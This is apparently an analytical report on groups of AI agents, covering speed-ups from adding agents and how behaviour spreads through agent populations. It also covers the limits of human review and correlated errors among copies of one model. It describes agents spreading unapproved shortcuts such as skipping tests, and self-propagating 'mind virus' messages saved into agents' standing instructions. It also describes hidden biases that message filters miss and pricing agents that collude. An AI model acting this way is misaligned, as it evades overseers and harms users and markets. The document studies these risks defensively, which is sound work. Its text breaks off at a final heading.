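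Economists have long studied how much faster a job gets done when more people work on it. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, applies one of their formulas to groups of AI agents:

speed-up = nᵞ, with γ = λ

or, in words, the number of agents raised to the power λ (the Greek letter lambda). As Understanding AI explains, economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter. At λ = 1, the work divides perfectly and a hundred agents are a hundred times as fast as one. At λ = 0, extra agents save no time at all.

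The same formula gives the total agent-hours. If one agent takes T hours to finish a task, n agents finish it in T/n^λ hours, using T × n^(1 − λ) agent-hours in total. Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which he notes is close to economists' estimates for human teams.

| Agents | Speed-up if λ = 0.5 | Total work if λ = 0.5 | Speed-up if λ = 0.7 | Total work if λ = 0.7 |
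|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 5 times | 2 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 10 times | 25 times | 4 times |
| 1,000 | 32 times | 32 times | 126 times | 8 times |
| 10,000 | 100 times | 100 times | 631 times | 16 times |

A job that takes one agent 100 hours would therefore take a hundred agents between 4 and 10 hours, or 400 to 1,000 agent-hours in total. Doubling the speed of any group requires about 2.7 times as many agents at λ = 0.7 and four times as many at λ = 0.5.

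The rows for large groups deserve less confidence, because they assume that λ stays the same at every size. A formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, makes a different assumption. If a fraction s of the work cannot be divided, the speed-up is

1/(s + (1 − s)/n)

which can never exceed 1/s. With s = 0.05, a hundred agents are about 17 times as fast as one, well within Ord's range. But ten thousand agents are only 20 times as fast, compared with 100 to 631 times under Ord's formula. Results for a hundred agents can fit both formulas and still leave the value of the next 9,900 agents almost entirely open.

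Training may also change λ. Noam Brown, who researches multi-agent reasoning at OpenAI, said in interviews reported by Understanding AI that the company now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them messaging tools and encourages them to reach goals together. OpenAI had trained its earlier reasoning models to work alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. Brown said that training models to work together was very difficult. An estimate of λ for one model therefore partly reflects how its developer trained it, and later models may divide work better.

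### Ten agents, a hundred and ten thousand

A direct way to test whether extra agents add speed or ability is to let the smaller group keep working. The extra agents added speed if the smaller group eventually reaches the same result, and ability if its score stays lower however long it runs.

Anthropic ran something close to this test with Claude Opus 5.5, a model it released in September 2026, comparing one agent with groups of 10, 30 and 100. The biggest improvement came between one agent and ten, according to Understanding AI's account of the model's system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model). In one comparison, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30 when all had two hours, but the smaller groups caught up when given more time. Above ten agents, then, extra agents mostly saved time. The comparison does not show whether going from one agent to ten added ability, because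 the groups that caught up already had at least ten agents.

The largest known case is harder to interpret. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had worked together to solve a famous mathematical problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The run took a few days. Even if the proof is correct, it doesn't show that the problem needed so many agents, because OpenAI has not repeated the run with fewer.

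Brown said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had no evidence that all 10,000 agents were necessary. A thousand might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not compared the two because runs of this size are so expensive. He gave most of the credit to the unreleased model the agents ran on: "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent."

Brown works for the company that made the model, and his 10% is a judgement rather than a measurement. But he specialises in multi-agent systems, which makes it notable that he gives them so little credit. Ord's formula shows why a smaller group might have been a sensible choice. If the run took three days and Ord's range for GPT-5.6 Sol also held for this model, a thousand agents would have needed about 10 to 15 days and used between a third and a half as many agent-hours. OpenAI may have paid for the extra agents mainly to get the answer a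 week or two earlier.

### Tasks that a single agent did not finish

The best evidence that groups of agents can outperform single agents is a paper released on 17 September 2026 by researchers at Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley. They compared several arrangements of cooperating agents with individual agents that had plenty of time and resources. Understanding AI reports that the groups still scored higher on some benchmarks, and that on one task only the group finished.

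If a single agent's performance levels off below a group's even with a generous budget, speed alone can't explain the difference. One possible reason is that the software eventually has to shorten a single agent's history, while a new agent can begin a subtask with an empty context. Another is that agents that start separately may try different approaches, whereas one agent may keep returning to its first idea. Both would give a group an advantage on long tasks even if its members were no more capable than the single agent.

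The groups had their largest advantage on long tasks where agents can check their progress along the way, probably because checks let a group keep good partial results and discard bad ones before other agents build on them. The finding is therefore more relevant to writing a program that must pass a series of tests than to choosing a research question or judging whether a game is fun, where progress is harder to check. It also comes from a small number of benchmarks, so how widely it applies is still unclear.

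The comparison also depends on the single agent's software. With a better way to summarise old work or restart after a failure, one agent might be able to finish the same task. The group's result would still be useful to someone who has only today's software, but using a group would be one of several ways around the limits of a single context.

### Forty-five agents searching for software flaws

Anthropic's experiments from August 2026 show how agents use, or fail to use, the chance to work together. In one, researchers told 45 agents, each with its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), to look for security flaws in the same 15 open-source projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's reports. A separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new.

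The usual method is simpler. Independent agents each search an assigned part of the code and have no contact. With both methods running on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic recorded these results:

| | Coordinating agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per flaw | About 102,000 | About 310,000 |

The coordinating group and the independent agents seemed to use a comparable number of tokens per flaw when Anthropic counted only flaws in each project's core directories. The raw figures make coordination look three times as efficient, but the independent agents had instructions to search only those directories, and roughly half of the flaws the coordinating group found lay outside them.

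By a simple estimate, the coordinating agents still come out slightly ahead. They found flaws at a roughly constant rate, so with 6.5 million tokens they would have found about 64, including about 32 in the core, compared with 21 for the independent agents. That gap is too small to be strong evidence, because the share in the core is given only as "roughly half" and each method has only one reported total for this model.

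Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so the coordinating group missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, despite using about four times as many tokens. Agents that were free to search anywhere could concentrate on places where flaws seemed easy to find, and some built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Agents with fixed assignments had to look in places that a free group might pass over. A company securing its software would therefore have reason to use both methods.

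Anthropic predicts that specialisation and coordination will eventually beat uncoordinated search. The experiment gives some support for this, but it changed both the contact between agents and their freedom to choose where to look. A fairer test would give independent agents the same freedom. It would also include a single agent with 27 million tokens, to show how much of the result depended on having a group.

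Changing the model had a large effect. A coordinating group running Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws, less than a sixth of the number found with Mythos Preview.

### Building a game with 10 to 80 agents

Flaw searches suit large groups because one agent's failure to spot a flaw doesn't spoil another agent's work. The parts of a program, however, have to fit together, so Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to create a text-based fantasy game playable on the web. Each agent had its own virtual machine. Each group shared a forum and a code repository, and had 12 hours to work. The researchers repeated the task with five Claude models.

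They also tried three sets of instructions. One told the agents to form teams, another specified the teams (such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing), and a third put one agent in charge as chief executive. The choice made little difference. All the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and a pace that didn't suit human players.

To measure coordination, the researchers counted pull requests, which are proposals to add changes to the main version of a program, and the share that were merged, or accepted. As groups grew from 10 to 80 agents, the merged share fell, steeply for the two oldest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, these models opened 876 and 980 requests but closed few of them. The agents abandoned many requests that conflicted with one another, and most of the code they wrote never became part of the game.

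Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their requests. A second measure, code sharing, shows how they did it. For each file that an agent worked on, the researchers calculated the share that other agents had written. They then averaged these shares, giving more weight to files in which the agent had written a larger part. For example, an agent that wrote 80% of one file and 20% of another would score

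(0.8 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.32

A score near 0 means that an agent worked almost entirely on its own files. The typical agent running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview scored low, so these groups avoided conflicts largely by working on separate files. In Simon's terms, they made the project nearly decomposable. This is a reasonable way to organise programmers, but they still have to make the separate parts work as one game. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five, combined a high merged share with a fairly high level of code sharing.

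The number of merged requests can therefore be a misleading measure of success, because it rises both when agents coordinate well and when they avoid work that requires coordination. Better merging also didn't produce a good game. Anthropic attributes the poor results to the models' lack of taste in this area and says they still need a lot of human direction. Using eighty agents didn't make up for this, because they all had the same poor sense of what makes a game enjoyable.

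### How far size buys ability

Present evidence suggests that going from one agent to about ten can add some ability as well as speed, provided the task is long and the agents can check their progress. Beyond that, extra agents mainly add speed. The Opus 5.5 comparison is the most direct support for this, because the smaller groups caught up, and Brown's account of the Navier–Stokes run also supports it. Given the Microsoft and Berkeley results, the conclusion may not apply to every task. The quality of the model seems to matter more than the number of copies, as the gap between 41 and 266 flaws suggests.

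The futurist Ramez Naam reaches a similar view in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, a guest essay on the blog Noahpinion. He argues that more agents solve many problems faster, but that their benefit on harder problems shrinks very quickly and may stop. He disputes studies that predict huge numbers of agents could improve AI fast enough to cause an intelligence explosion, a loop in which AI systems design ever better successors. According to Naam, these studies assume much larger gains from a hundred agents than experiments have found, and the gap grows to several orders of magnitude for a billion agents.

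That extrapolation is a weak point for both sides. A billion agents is ten million times as many as a hundred, and no experiment has covered more than a tiny part of that range. Naam acknowledges that there is less data than he would like and that better ways of dividing problems could change the conclusion.

Speed can also lead to greater ability over time. Agents that run experiments on how to improve AI do not become more capable themselves, but their work may make the next model more capable. Understanding AI makes this argument and points out that AI research resembles the long, checkable tasks on which the Microsoft and Berkeley groups did best. The argument is good for research made up of many separate experiments. It is weaker when each experiment takes days and depends on the result of the previous one, because extra agents then spend much of their time waiting.

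Brown does not expect a hundredfold speed-up of AI research soon, but he doesn't rule out a threefold one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that internal measures do not show AI doubling the pace of the company's development over a sustained period. It also says the model is far from able to replace Anthropic's research scientists and engineers.

Cheaper computing will make large groups of agents more common, however efficient they are. *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian news report, summarises an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind. He estimates that the effective computing power available for AI has grown at least tenfold a year over the past decade, and that the number of agents the world can run may rise more than a thousandfold by 2030. If the computing trend continued for another year, ten agents would cost about what one costs now. At Ord's values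 of λ, a thousand times as many agents would finish a suitable task 32 to 126 times as fast. Genewein lists coordination among agents as a possible route to superintelligence, but he warns that coordination losses grow with the number of agents and that errors spread between them.

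## Large populations: how behaviour spreads and how much of it people can check

Suppose one agent in a large group finds a way to skip a slow test and describes it in a shared forum. Other agents read the post when they look for advice. Most ignore it, but a few try the shortcut, and some of those mention it in their own posts or files, which more agents read. An agent stops using the shortcut when its software clears its history, a person corrects it or a new instruction overrides it. If agents pick up the shortcut faster than they drop it, it can become normal practice before anyone has approved it.

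### The epidemic threshold

Epidemiologists have a formula for this race. Let b be the rate at which an agent with the habit passes it along one link, and r the rate at which an agent loses it. The habit can persist only if

b/r > 1/ρ

where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the contact network. One way to find ρ is to give every agent the number 1 and then repeatedly replace each agent's number with the sum of its neighbours' numbers. The numbers settle into growing by a steady average factor per step, and that factor is ρ. While the habit is still rare, each agent that has it therefore produces new adopters at a rate of about bρ and drops out at rate r.

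| Network of 100 agents | Largest eigenvalue | b/r must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 0.5 |
| Star | About 10 | 0.1 |
| All-to-all | 99 | 0.01 |

In the star, a habit at the centre can spread to 99 workers, and each of them can pass it back to the centre. Two steps therefore multiply its spread by 99, an average factor of √99, or about 10, per step.

If agents keep a habit for ten hours on average, r is 0.1 per hour. If they pass it along each link at a rate of 0.02 per hour, b/r is 0.2. At these rates, the habit dies out on the ring but can persist in the other two networks. A habit can still die out above the threshold, especially on a ring, where an agent's few neighbours have often had the habit already.

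The table assumes that every link carries the habit at the same rate, but an agent with 99 contacts may read no more posts than an agent with two. If each agent reads a fixed number of posts, b falls as the number of links rises, and the ring and the all-to-all network have the same threshold. Extra links therefore add the most risk when agents read everything they receive.

### Where the comparison with disease fails

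Agents often need to hear a claim several times before they adopt it, whereas one contact can be enough to catch a disease. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that adoption follows an S-shaped curve, in which the first exposures have little effect and adoption then rises steeply. The curve shifts with the plausibility of the claim, the reliability of its source and what the agent already believes. Beliefs also spread further in clustered networks, where an agent's contacts are also connected to one another. Clustering tends to slow a disease because many contacts are with people who have already caught it, but repeated contact helps a belief spread, an effect that ρ does not capture.

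The same experiments show that an established belief is harder to remove than to prevent. Returning b/r to a level at which the belief could never have taken hold may therefore not remove it.

Agents can also acquire the same behaviour without contact with each other. Anderson distinguishes behaviour that spreads between agents from behaviour that agents pick up from a shared environment, such as a code repository or a popular website that thousands of agents read. If something in that environment causes misbehaviour, many agents may misbehave at once, and cutting the links between them would not help.

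### Conventions that nobody chose

A habit can spread through a population without a single originator. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired agents at random from a group of 24. Each agent in a pair picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents could see their own last five games, but their instructions did not mention a wider group, and nothing rewarded agreement beyond the pair. Groups running three of the four models still settled on a single letter by the 15th round, while groups running the fourth took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents reached agreement at a similar speed.

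No letter was better than another, so each should have won about equally often, but some won far more than their share. A test with only two letters, Q and M, shows how this can happen. With no history, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is statistically no different from an even split, so a test of one agent without a history would find no bias. By the third game, the figure was 56.3%, because the model responded unevenly to its own failures. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time. After the mirror-image history, it should have chosen Q just as often, but it did so only 45% of the time. Small leads like this grow because agents then meet the favoured letter more often in successful games.

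Once a group had agreed on a letter, Ashery and colleagues introduced committed agents, which always used the other letter. The share needed to change the convention ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% (16 agents in a group of 24), depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. A similar experiment with people had found a threshold of 25%, but these results suggest that no single percentage is safe for agents.

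The experiment used arbitrary letters, random pairs and older models, with every agent in a group running the same model. Conventions about important matters, such as when to ask a person for approval, may behave differently. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports that language-model agents shifted the expressions that mixed groups of people and agents settled on, although the agents were not mediators. In some conditions the groups agreed strongly on vaguer, more abstract expressions, and people resisted the agents' wording least in those conditions. An observer who saw only the final agreement might not notice the agents' influence.

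### How large a group can agree

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, looked for the largest group that could reach full agreement. Each agent started with opinion A or B at random, with no reason to prefer either. One agent at a time then saw a list of everyone else's opinions and chose again. If m is the balance of opinion, from −1 (all B) to 1 (all A), the chance that an agent chooses A is roughly

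P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here β measures how strongly an agent follows the majority, and at β = 0 it chooses at random. When everyone agrees, each agent still has about an e^(−2β) chance of breaking away, so a group of N agents will have about Ne^(−2β) dissenters on average. That number falls below one when β exceeds half the natural logarithm of N. This threshold rises with group size, from about 2 for 50 agents to about 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also fell in larger groups, which made agreement harder still.

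De Marzo and colleagues estimated that the largest group that could agree was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. They found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in groups of up to 1,000. They put the limit for informal human groups at about 200. These models are now old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

A newer test suggests that deliberate agreement is still difficult. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had agents try to agree on a number over a network that connected every agent to every other. The agents had no preference about which number they settled on. Even without hostile agents, groups did not agree reliably, and larger groups did worse. Most failures were stalls and timeouts.

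The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ. An agent that sees how many agents hold each of two opinions can join the majority, whereas Berdoz and colleagues' agents had to converge on one value out of many. Together with the letter game, the findings suggest that a population may fall into a shared habit more easily than it can deliberately agree to drop it.

### Messages designed to spread

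The habits above spread because agents found them useful or familiar. An attacker could instead write a message designed to make agents pass it on. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this threat in *Mind Viruses*. They define a "mind virus" as an idea or goal that leads any agent that adopts it to transmit it to others. To find effective ones, they had a language model rewrite candidate messages over several generations and kept those that spread best.

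In one setting, six agents shared a programming project, and the researchers instructed one of them to promote an idea. They counted another agent as infected only if its memory file contained a clear argument for the idea at the end. Harmless ideas, such as a love of whales, generally spread better than harmful ones. A harmful idea about AI dominance spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Ideas spread much less when the first agent could reach the team only through one other agent. Agents went as far as probing the computer system they ran on in only one of 20 trials with the harmful idea.

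The other setting was a chain of brief meetings between two agents. After each meeting the software cleared their histories, so a message could survive only in their files. If an agent that carries the message passes it to each agent it meets with probability p, the number of carriers tends to grow when each carrier meets more than 1/p others. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested messages that asked agents to perform a particular action. Of the agents that became carriers, 88% saved the message in a file that their software loads into their standing instructions, and these agents passed it on 55% of the time. The 12% that saved it elsewhere passed it on only 17% of the time, mostly because they never tried. The weighted average is about 50%, so such a message could spread to a growing number of agents if each carrier met more than two others. Builders could remove much of this risk by not letting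 agents edit their own standing instructions.

The chain also differed from the spread of disease in that agents reworded what they passed on. The content often changed while the urge to share it survived. For example, a claim about the importance of American technology turned into a note about the Linux system the agents ran on. Messages that asked for word-for-word copying kept their content much better.

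A short paragraph in an agent's instructions that warned of self-spreading ideas stopped nearly all transmission, and it still worked when the researchers evolved new messages against it. Some warned agents even persuaded infected ones to delete the message. Agents with a coding task passed messages on less, largely because the task distracted them. Evolving messages failed to produce a successful one for a simulated social network, where unrelated posts diluted the messages and agents were more suspicious. Messages spread moderately there only when the researchers added conventional malware. The researchers also searched Moltbook, a real social network for agents, and found several attempts but no evidence of a very successful one.

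Papadopoulos and colleagues call the threat real but currently limited, which fits their results. Most of the tests probably made spread easier than it would be in practice, since many of the agents had little else to do. But the researchers tuned their messages mainly to two models and made only limited attempts to defeat the strongest defences. Anderson suggests another reading, that realistic spread may be hard to simulate. Large outbreaks would also be harder to end than small ones, because reset agents could catch the message again from infected agents that people had missed. People would therefore need to reset most of the infected agents at the same time.

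### A bias that message filters miss

Some influence between agents involves no instruction that a filter could search for. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) used a chain of six agents running a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They told the first agent to favour a three-digit number. Because of some association the model had learned in training, that number made it more likely to name a certain animal as its favourite. The agents discussed the number, and the researchers discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal.

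The preference still travelled down the chain, but it weakened. In the lion experiment, the strongest number made the first agent name a lion 66 times as often as random numbers did, and the sixth agent about 6 times as often. Averaged over ten chosen numbers, the factor fell from 20 to 2. Random numbers are the baseline because talking about any number could change the answers. Across ten animals, the difference from that baseline at the sixth agent was statistically clear for only three.

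Effects on honesty were much smaller. The researchers chose numbers that made the model more or less accurate on questions about common misconceptions, then passed them along a chain of three agents. The third agent was 74.6% accurate with the best number and 73.3% accurate with the worst. An explicit instruction to behave badly lowered the model's accuracy much more, from 78.7% to 63.4%.

A message filter misses this kind of influence because the text contains neither a mention of the animal nor a request to change any answer. Rewording the messages doesn't reliably remove the bias, since it persisted even though each agent in the chain wrote its own. But the bias weakens with distance, whereas Papadopoulos and colleagues' best messages spread at a nearly constant rate at each step. On this evidence, a hidden bias is more likely to affect an agent's close contacts than to spread through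 a whole population. Weckbecker and colleagues expect a star network to be especially vulnerable for that reason, though they did not test one.

### Reading everything

A person who spends one minute on each of 70,000 messages needs

70,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 1,170 hours

or about 29 working weeks. The number is realistic: agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in the July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face. Thirty reviewers could read that many messages in a week, but the attack would be long over.

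The number of people needed at any moment to review every message is the number of agents, times the messages each sends per hour, times the hours it takes to read one. If a thousand agents each send six messages an hour and each message takes one minute to read, 100 people must be reading at all times. Review often takes longer than that, because the reviewer has to read earlier messages or open a file to understand what an agent meant.

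### What a sample misses

Sampling looks like the obvious answer. If 1% of agents show a behaviour, the chance that a random sample of s agents includes none of them is about

0.99ˢ

A sample of 100 misses the behaviour 37% of the time, a sample of 300 about 5%, and a sample of 459 about 1%. These figures are almost the same for ten thousand agents as for a million, so the sample need not grow with the population.

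These figures hold only if reviewers always recognise the behaviour in an agent that has it. If 1% of agents have it and reviewers recognise it only half the time, a sample of 300 agents misses it 22% of the time. Reading more messages may not help at all with a hidden bias of the kind Weckbecker and colleagues studied. Sampling messages is also much less likely to find the behaviour than sampling agents. If the same 1% of agents show it in only one message in fifty, it appears in one message in 5,000 overall, and a sample of 300 messages misses it 94% of the time.

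Clustering causes a more serious error. Suppose 10,000 agents work in 100 teams of 100, and every agent in one team has picked up a bad habit. That is again 1% of all agents. A reviewer who wants to understand the context picks three teams at random and reads the work of all 300 members. The chance of missing the habit is now 97%, because the reviewer has in effect checked three things and not 300. Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

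s / (1 + (k − 1)c)

where k is the number of agents sampled in each team and c is how strongly teammates resemble one another, from 0 to 1. At c = 1, the 300 agents count as three. Even at c = 0.1, they count as only about 28.

Behaviour that spreads by contact is likely to cluster in this way, since agents copy the posts and files of their own group. Drawing 300 agents at random from the whole population would bring the chance of a miss back to about 5%. Taking three from every team would be better still, because the sample would certainly include members of the affected team. If one agent has the habit, the reviewer should then check the agents that read its messages.

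A sample spread across teams can still miss behaviour that is concentrated in a short period. If a shared file makes all 10,000 agents misbehave for 100 minutes in a week, the behaviour takes up about 1% of their working time. A reviewer who samples only on Monday morning will probably miss it, however many agents the sample includes. Continuous checks would catch it, but perhaps only after most of the damage has been done.

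### Summaries, statistics and limits

Automated summaries do the most to increase how much people can check. If a model condenses every 100 messages into one summary that takes three minutes to read, a person can cover 70,000 messages in 35 hours. But that person won't see what the summaries leave out, and the same model may leave out the same kind of detail every time. A message that persuades working agents might also influence the model that summarises their work. Anderson notes that nobody yet knows whether such influence can spread to monitors.

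A filter that flags suspicious messages avoids some of this loss, since people read the originals. Suppose 14 of the 70,000 messages show the problem, and the filter catches them all but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers then have about 714 messages to read, which takes about 12 hours. Only one flag in 51 is genuine, but the reviewers find every case the filter can recognise by reading about 1% of the messages.

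Population-level statistics cover every agent and require almost no reading. Useful ones include the number of messages per hour, the number of agents editing a file, and the share of posts that are nearly identical. The share of nearly identical posts would have been a good way to detect the most durable messages in Papadopoulos and colleagues' work, which depended on exact copying. Regular test questions could reveal some changes that message filters miss. Weckbecker and colleagues detected the hidden bias by asking the agents about animals after the conversation.

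An average over the whole population can still hide a local outbreak. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) examines when a simulation can replace a society of language-model agents with a simple model of its average member. If all agents react to the same signal, such as an inflation rate, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of agents. If they react to their neighbours or their own community, the error levels off or grows. Monitoring dashboards have the same problem. If one team of 100 triples its messages in a population of 10,000, the total rises by only 2%. The change is obvious only in that team's figures, so dashboards should group statistics by which agents communicate with each other.

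Limits on how many messages agents send, or on how many agents there are, reduce the amount people need to check. Ten people reading for eight hours a day, at one message a minute, can cover 4,800 messages. That allows 100 agents 48 messages each per day, or 1,000 agents fewer than five. Such a cap is strict, and agents could get round it with longer messages or shared files unless it covers those too. Limiting the number of agents may do less harm than it seems, since most evidence so far suggests that beyond about ten, extra agents mainly save time.

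Slower communication can also stop a habit from spreading. Halving the rate at which agents read one another's posts would lower b/r from 0.2, its value in the earlier example, to 0.1, just below the threshold for a star of 100 agents. In an all-to-all network of the same size, the same ratio would still be about ten times the threshold. The builder would also have to remove links, reset agents more often or make them less likely to adopt what they read.

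## Copies of one model: shared errors and what diversity corrects

Agents that run the same model start with the same tendencies, so many of them may make the same mistake within an hour without exchanging a message. These correlated failures limit how much a team gains from extra members, whether those members vote on an answer or check one another's work.

### Why copies act alike

Copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers it learned in training. For any given history, the weights determine the probability of each possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Copies can therefore produce different text only if their histories or random picks differ. Copies in one project usually have similar instructions, tools and files, so their histories differ little at first.

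This effect can be strong. In Anthropic's programming project, 18 of 30 agents named their line of development "mvp-game-loop". If each agent had a 60% chance of choosing that name, 18 would choose it on average. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by following rays of light) or a compiler that can compile its own code. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could communicate.

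Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and often run on different models. It still expects them to act much more alike than people would in the same situation.

### What a vote can correct

Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

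10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵ ≈ 0.942

The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five correct answers, so a majority vote is right 94.2% of the time. If the agents are perfectly correlated, they all give the same answer, and the vote is right only 80% of the time.

Copies of one model fall between these extremes. Some of their errors are slips that another copy would probably avoid, while others come from the weights, and nearly every copy makes them. Voting removes the slips but makes the shared errors more consistent. For example, a model might be right 95% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest, which again averages 80%. A vote of five copies gets almost all the easier questions right but only about 6% of the hard ones, for a total of 81%. With a hundred copies, the total falls back to 80% because the majority is wrong on practically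 every hard question.

A similar limit applies when agents estimate a number, such as the cost of a project, and a coordinator averages their estimates. If each estimate has variance σ² and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ, the average of n estimates has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Independent estimates would give σ²/n, so the group is worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents. This has the same form as the effective sample size for agents in teams. With ρ = 0.3, a hundred agents count as about 3.3, and even a million cannot exceed 1/0.3, or 3.33. Ten agents with ρ = 0.1 count as 5.3, so a small group with less similar errors can be worth more than a much larger one. The formula measures the precision of an average, and the effective number does not translate directly into the success rate of a vote.

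### When every part must succeed

In a vote, the group can succeed even if some members fail. Many jobs don't allow this. If five agents each write one part of a program and the program needs all five parts, a single failure is enough to stop it. Correlation then has the opposite effect on the chance of success:

| Five agents, each right 80% of the time | Independent | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|
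| All five succeed | 32.8% | 80% |
| At least one fails | 67.2% | 20% |
| All five fail | 0.03% | 20% |

In both columns, one agent in five fails on average. Correlation concentrates the failures in fewer runs, so most runs have none and the bad runs have many. This helps if any single failure ruins the job. It is dangerous if the agents are each other's backup, or if they serve separate users who could cope with occasional errors but not with a simultaneous breakdown.

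### Copies in a queue and in a market

Similar behaviour can also cause trouble when agents compete for the same resource. An agent that constantly requests access to a busy system may get ahead of agents that ask less often. If every agent does this, none gains an advantage and the system jams. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, only about one request in 20,500 succeeded.

Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, but says this depends on their instructions and on how readily the model cooperates. Computer networks have long used a simpler remedy, in which each device waits a random time before trying again. Ordinary software should generate the delay, because copies of a model asked to pick one at random might favour the same number, much as Ashery and colleagues' agents favoured certain letters.

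Similar sellers can keep prices high in a market. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game where each paid the same wholesale price and aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, the agents began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list of offers. They did not need the long training that the Q-learning programs went through.

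Equal prices alone do not prove collusion, because strong competition would also push identical sellers towards one price, close to cost. The evidence of collusion is clearest in the version with the private channel, where the agents stated their agreement explicitly. Similar agents do not always cooperate, however. Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Although the agents could communicate, they all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time.

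### Different models, similar mistakes

Using different models corrects shared errors only if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether they do, using two large collections of multiple-choice answers. The collection from Hugging Face covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the one from Stanford's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both models chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

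When two models both answered a HELM question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Shared errors can change the result of a vote. If two of five agents are right and the other three each choose a different wrong answer, the right answer still has the most votes. If those three choose the same wrong answer, the wrong answer wins by three votes to two.

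These percentages measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, but not how often they are wrong on the same questions. They are therefore not values of ρ, and it would be a mistake to put 0.6 into the formula for the effective number.

Models from the same developer had more errors in common, as did models with the same basic architecture. On Hugging Face, a shared developer raised the agreement rate by 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture by 7.6. On HELM, a shared developer raised it by 2.2 points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised it by about 5.5. Models from different developers can also share errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A team split evenly between these two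 models would have a Shannon entropy of 1, the same as a team split evenly between two truly different models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that also covers the questions the models get right. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

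κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

As with Cohen's kappa, 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement. By chance, two models that are each 80% accurate on four-option questions would both be right on 64% of them and give the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is 0.147/0.347, or about 0.42. The full measure, called CAPA, also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it can distinguish a near-tie from a confident choice.

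Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. This trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Question difficulty explained little of it, and its cause is still unknown.

Both studies mainly used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, so their exact figures may not hold for current agents that work for hours with tools. Still, their shared finding suggests that better models may provide less of the diversity that voting needs.

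A hiring simulation by Kim, Garg and colleagues shows that mixing models can help a great deal even if their rankings are not independent. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job description and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 75% if all the firms had used one model with one ranking, and 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the rankings had been random and independent. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap between 20% and 0.3%.

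### When one good model beats a mixture

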